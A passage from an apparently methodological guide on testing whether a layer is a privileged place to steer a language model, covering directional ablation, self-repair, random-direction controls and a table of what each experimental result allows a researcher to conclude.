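where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and μ is the average residual stream on neutral prompts. This sets the stream's position along v̂ to its neutral value and leaves everything else unchanged. If the behaviour disappears, the direction was necessary on those prompts.

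A layer can play a special part in a model's normal behaviour without being a special place to steer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a request when the total signal along one direction reaches 1.5, and that layers 12, 13 and 14 each add 1 to it on harmful requests. Removing one layer's contribution leaves 2, so the model still refuses and no single layer is necessary. Adding 2 to the signal at any of the three layers makes the model refuse a harmless request. Now suppose that layer 14 adds all 3 units by itself. Removing its contribution stops the refusals, but steering may still work equally well at all three layers.

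Blocking a direction in the residual stream at one layer also removes what earlier layers wrote along that direction, so it does not isolate that layer's contribution. Every layer between the one that writes the information and the one that uses it can then look necessary. To test a single layer, such as layer 14, a researcher would remove the direction only from what that layer adds to the stream.

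Self-repair can make a layer look less important than it is, because later layers can restore what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's early layers, for example, later layers largely restored it. If a behaviour survives removing a direction at one layer, the researcher should check whether the signal along that direction has returned a few layers later. Removing the direction at every layer prevents this, as in the experiment on clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B, but then the result doesn't show which layer mattered.

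Blocking a random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, such a direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of the residual stream's squared length, so blocking it changes almost nothing. A fairer control blocks an unrelated direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along v̂.

Blocking can also test whether steering at two layers works by the same mechanism, as in the experiments on MLPs in Gemma 3 27B. The researcher injects a vector at layer 13, blocks each later head and MLP in turn, then repeats this with the injection at layer 14. If blocking the same components removes the effect at both layers, the two share at least part of their mechanism.

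### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

The conclusions in this table apply only to the model, behaviour, prompts and type of vector in the experiment:

| Result on new questions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With each layer's best vector and strength, the whole 90% interval for the candidate's lead is above the margin for every neighbour | The layer is privileged |
| The candidate is significantly ahead, but the 90% interval is within the margin | The layer is slightly better, but not privileged |
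| The 90% interval for every pair of layers is within the margin | The layers form a plateau |
| The difference is not significant, and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | Undecided, so the test needs more questions or more vectors |
| The peak disappears after tuning the strength at each layer | The peak came from unequal strengths |
| The peak appears with difference-in-means vectors but not with trained ones | The layer is a better source of difference-in-means vectors, but not a better place to inject |
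| Re-made vectors work at the next layer, but the transferred vector does not | The next layer is a good place to steer, but needs a different vector |
| The transferred vector works at the next layer, but the re-made one does not | The next layer is a good place to inject, but the recipe does not find a good vector there |
| Random vectors work as well as the real one | The effect is not specific to the steering direction |
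| Steering works, but the behaviour survives when the direction is blocked | The direction is sufficient at that layer, but the test does not show that it is necessary |
| Blocking the direction in the stream removes the behaviour, but adding it has no effect | The behaviour depends on the direction, but also needs something else |
| Blocking the direction only in what one layer adds removes the behaviour | That layer's contribution is necessary, but other layers may be equally good places to steer |
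| Steering at two layers has equal effects | Both layers work, but the mechanisms may differ |
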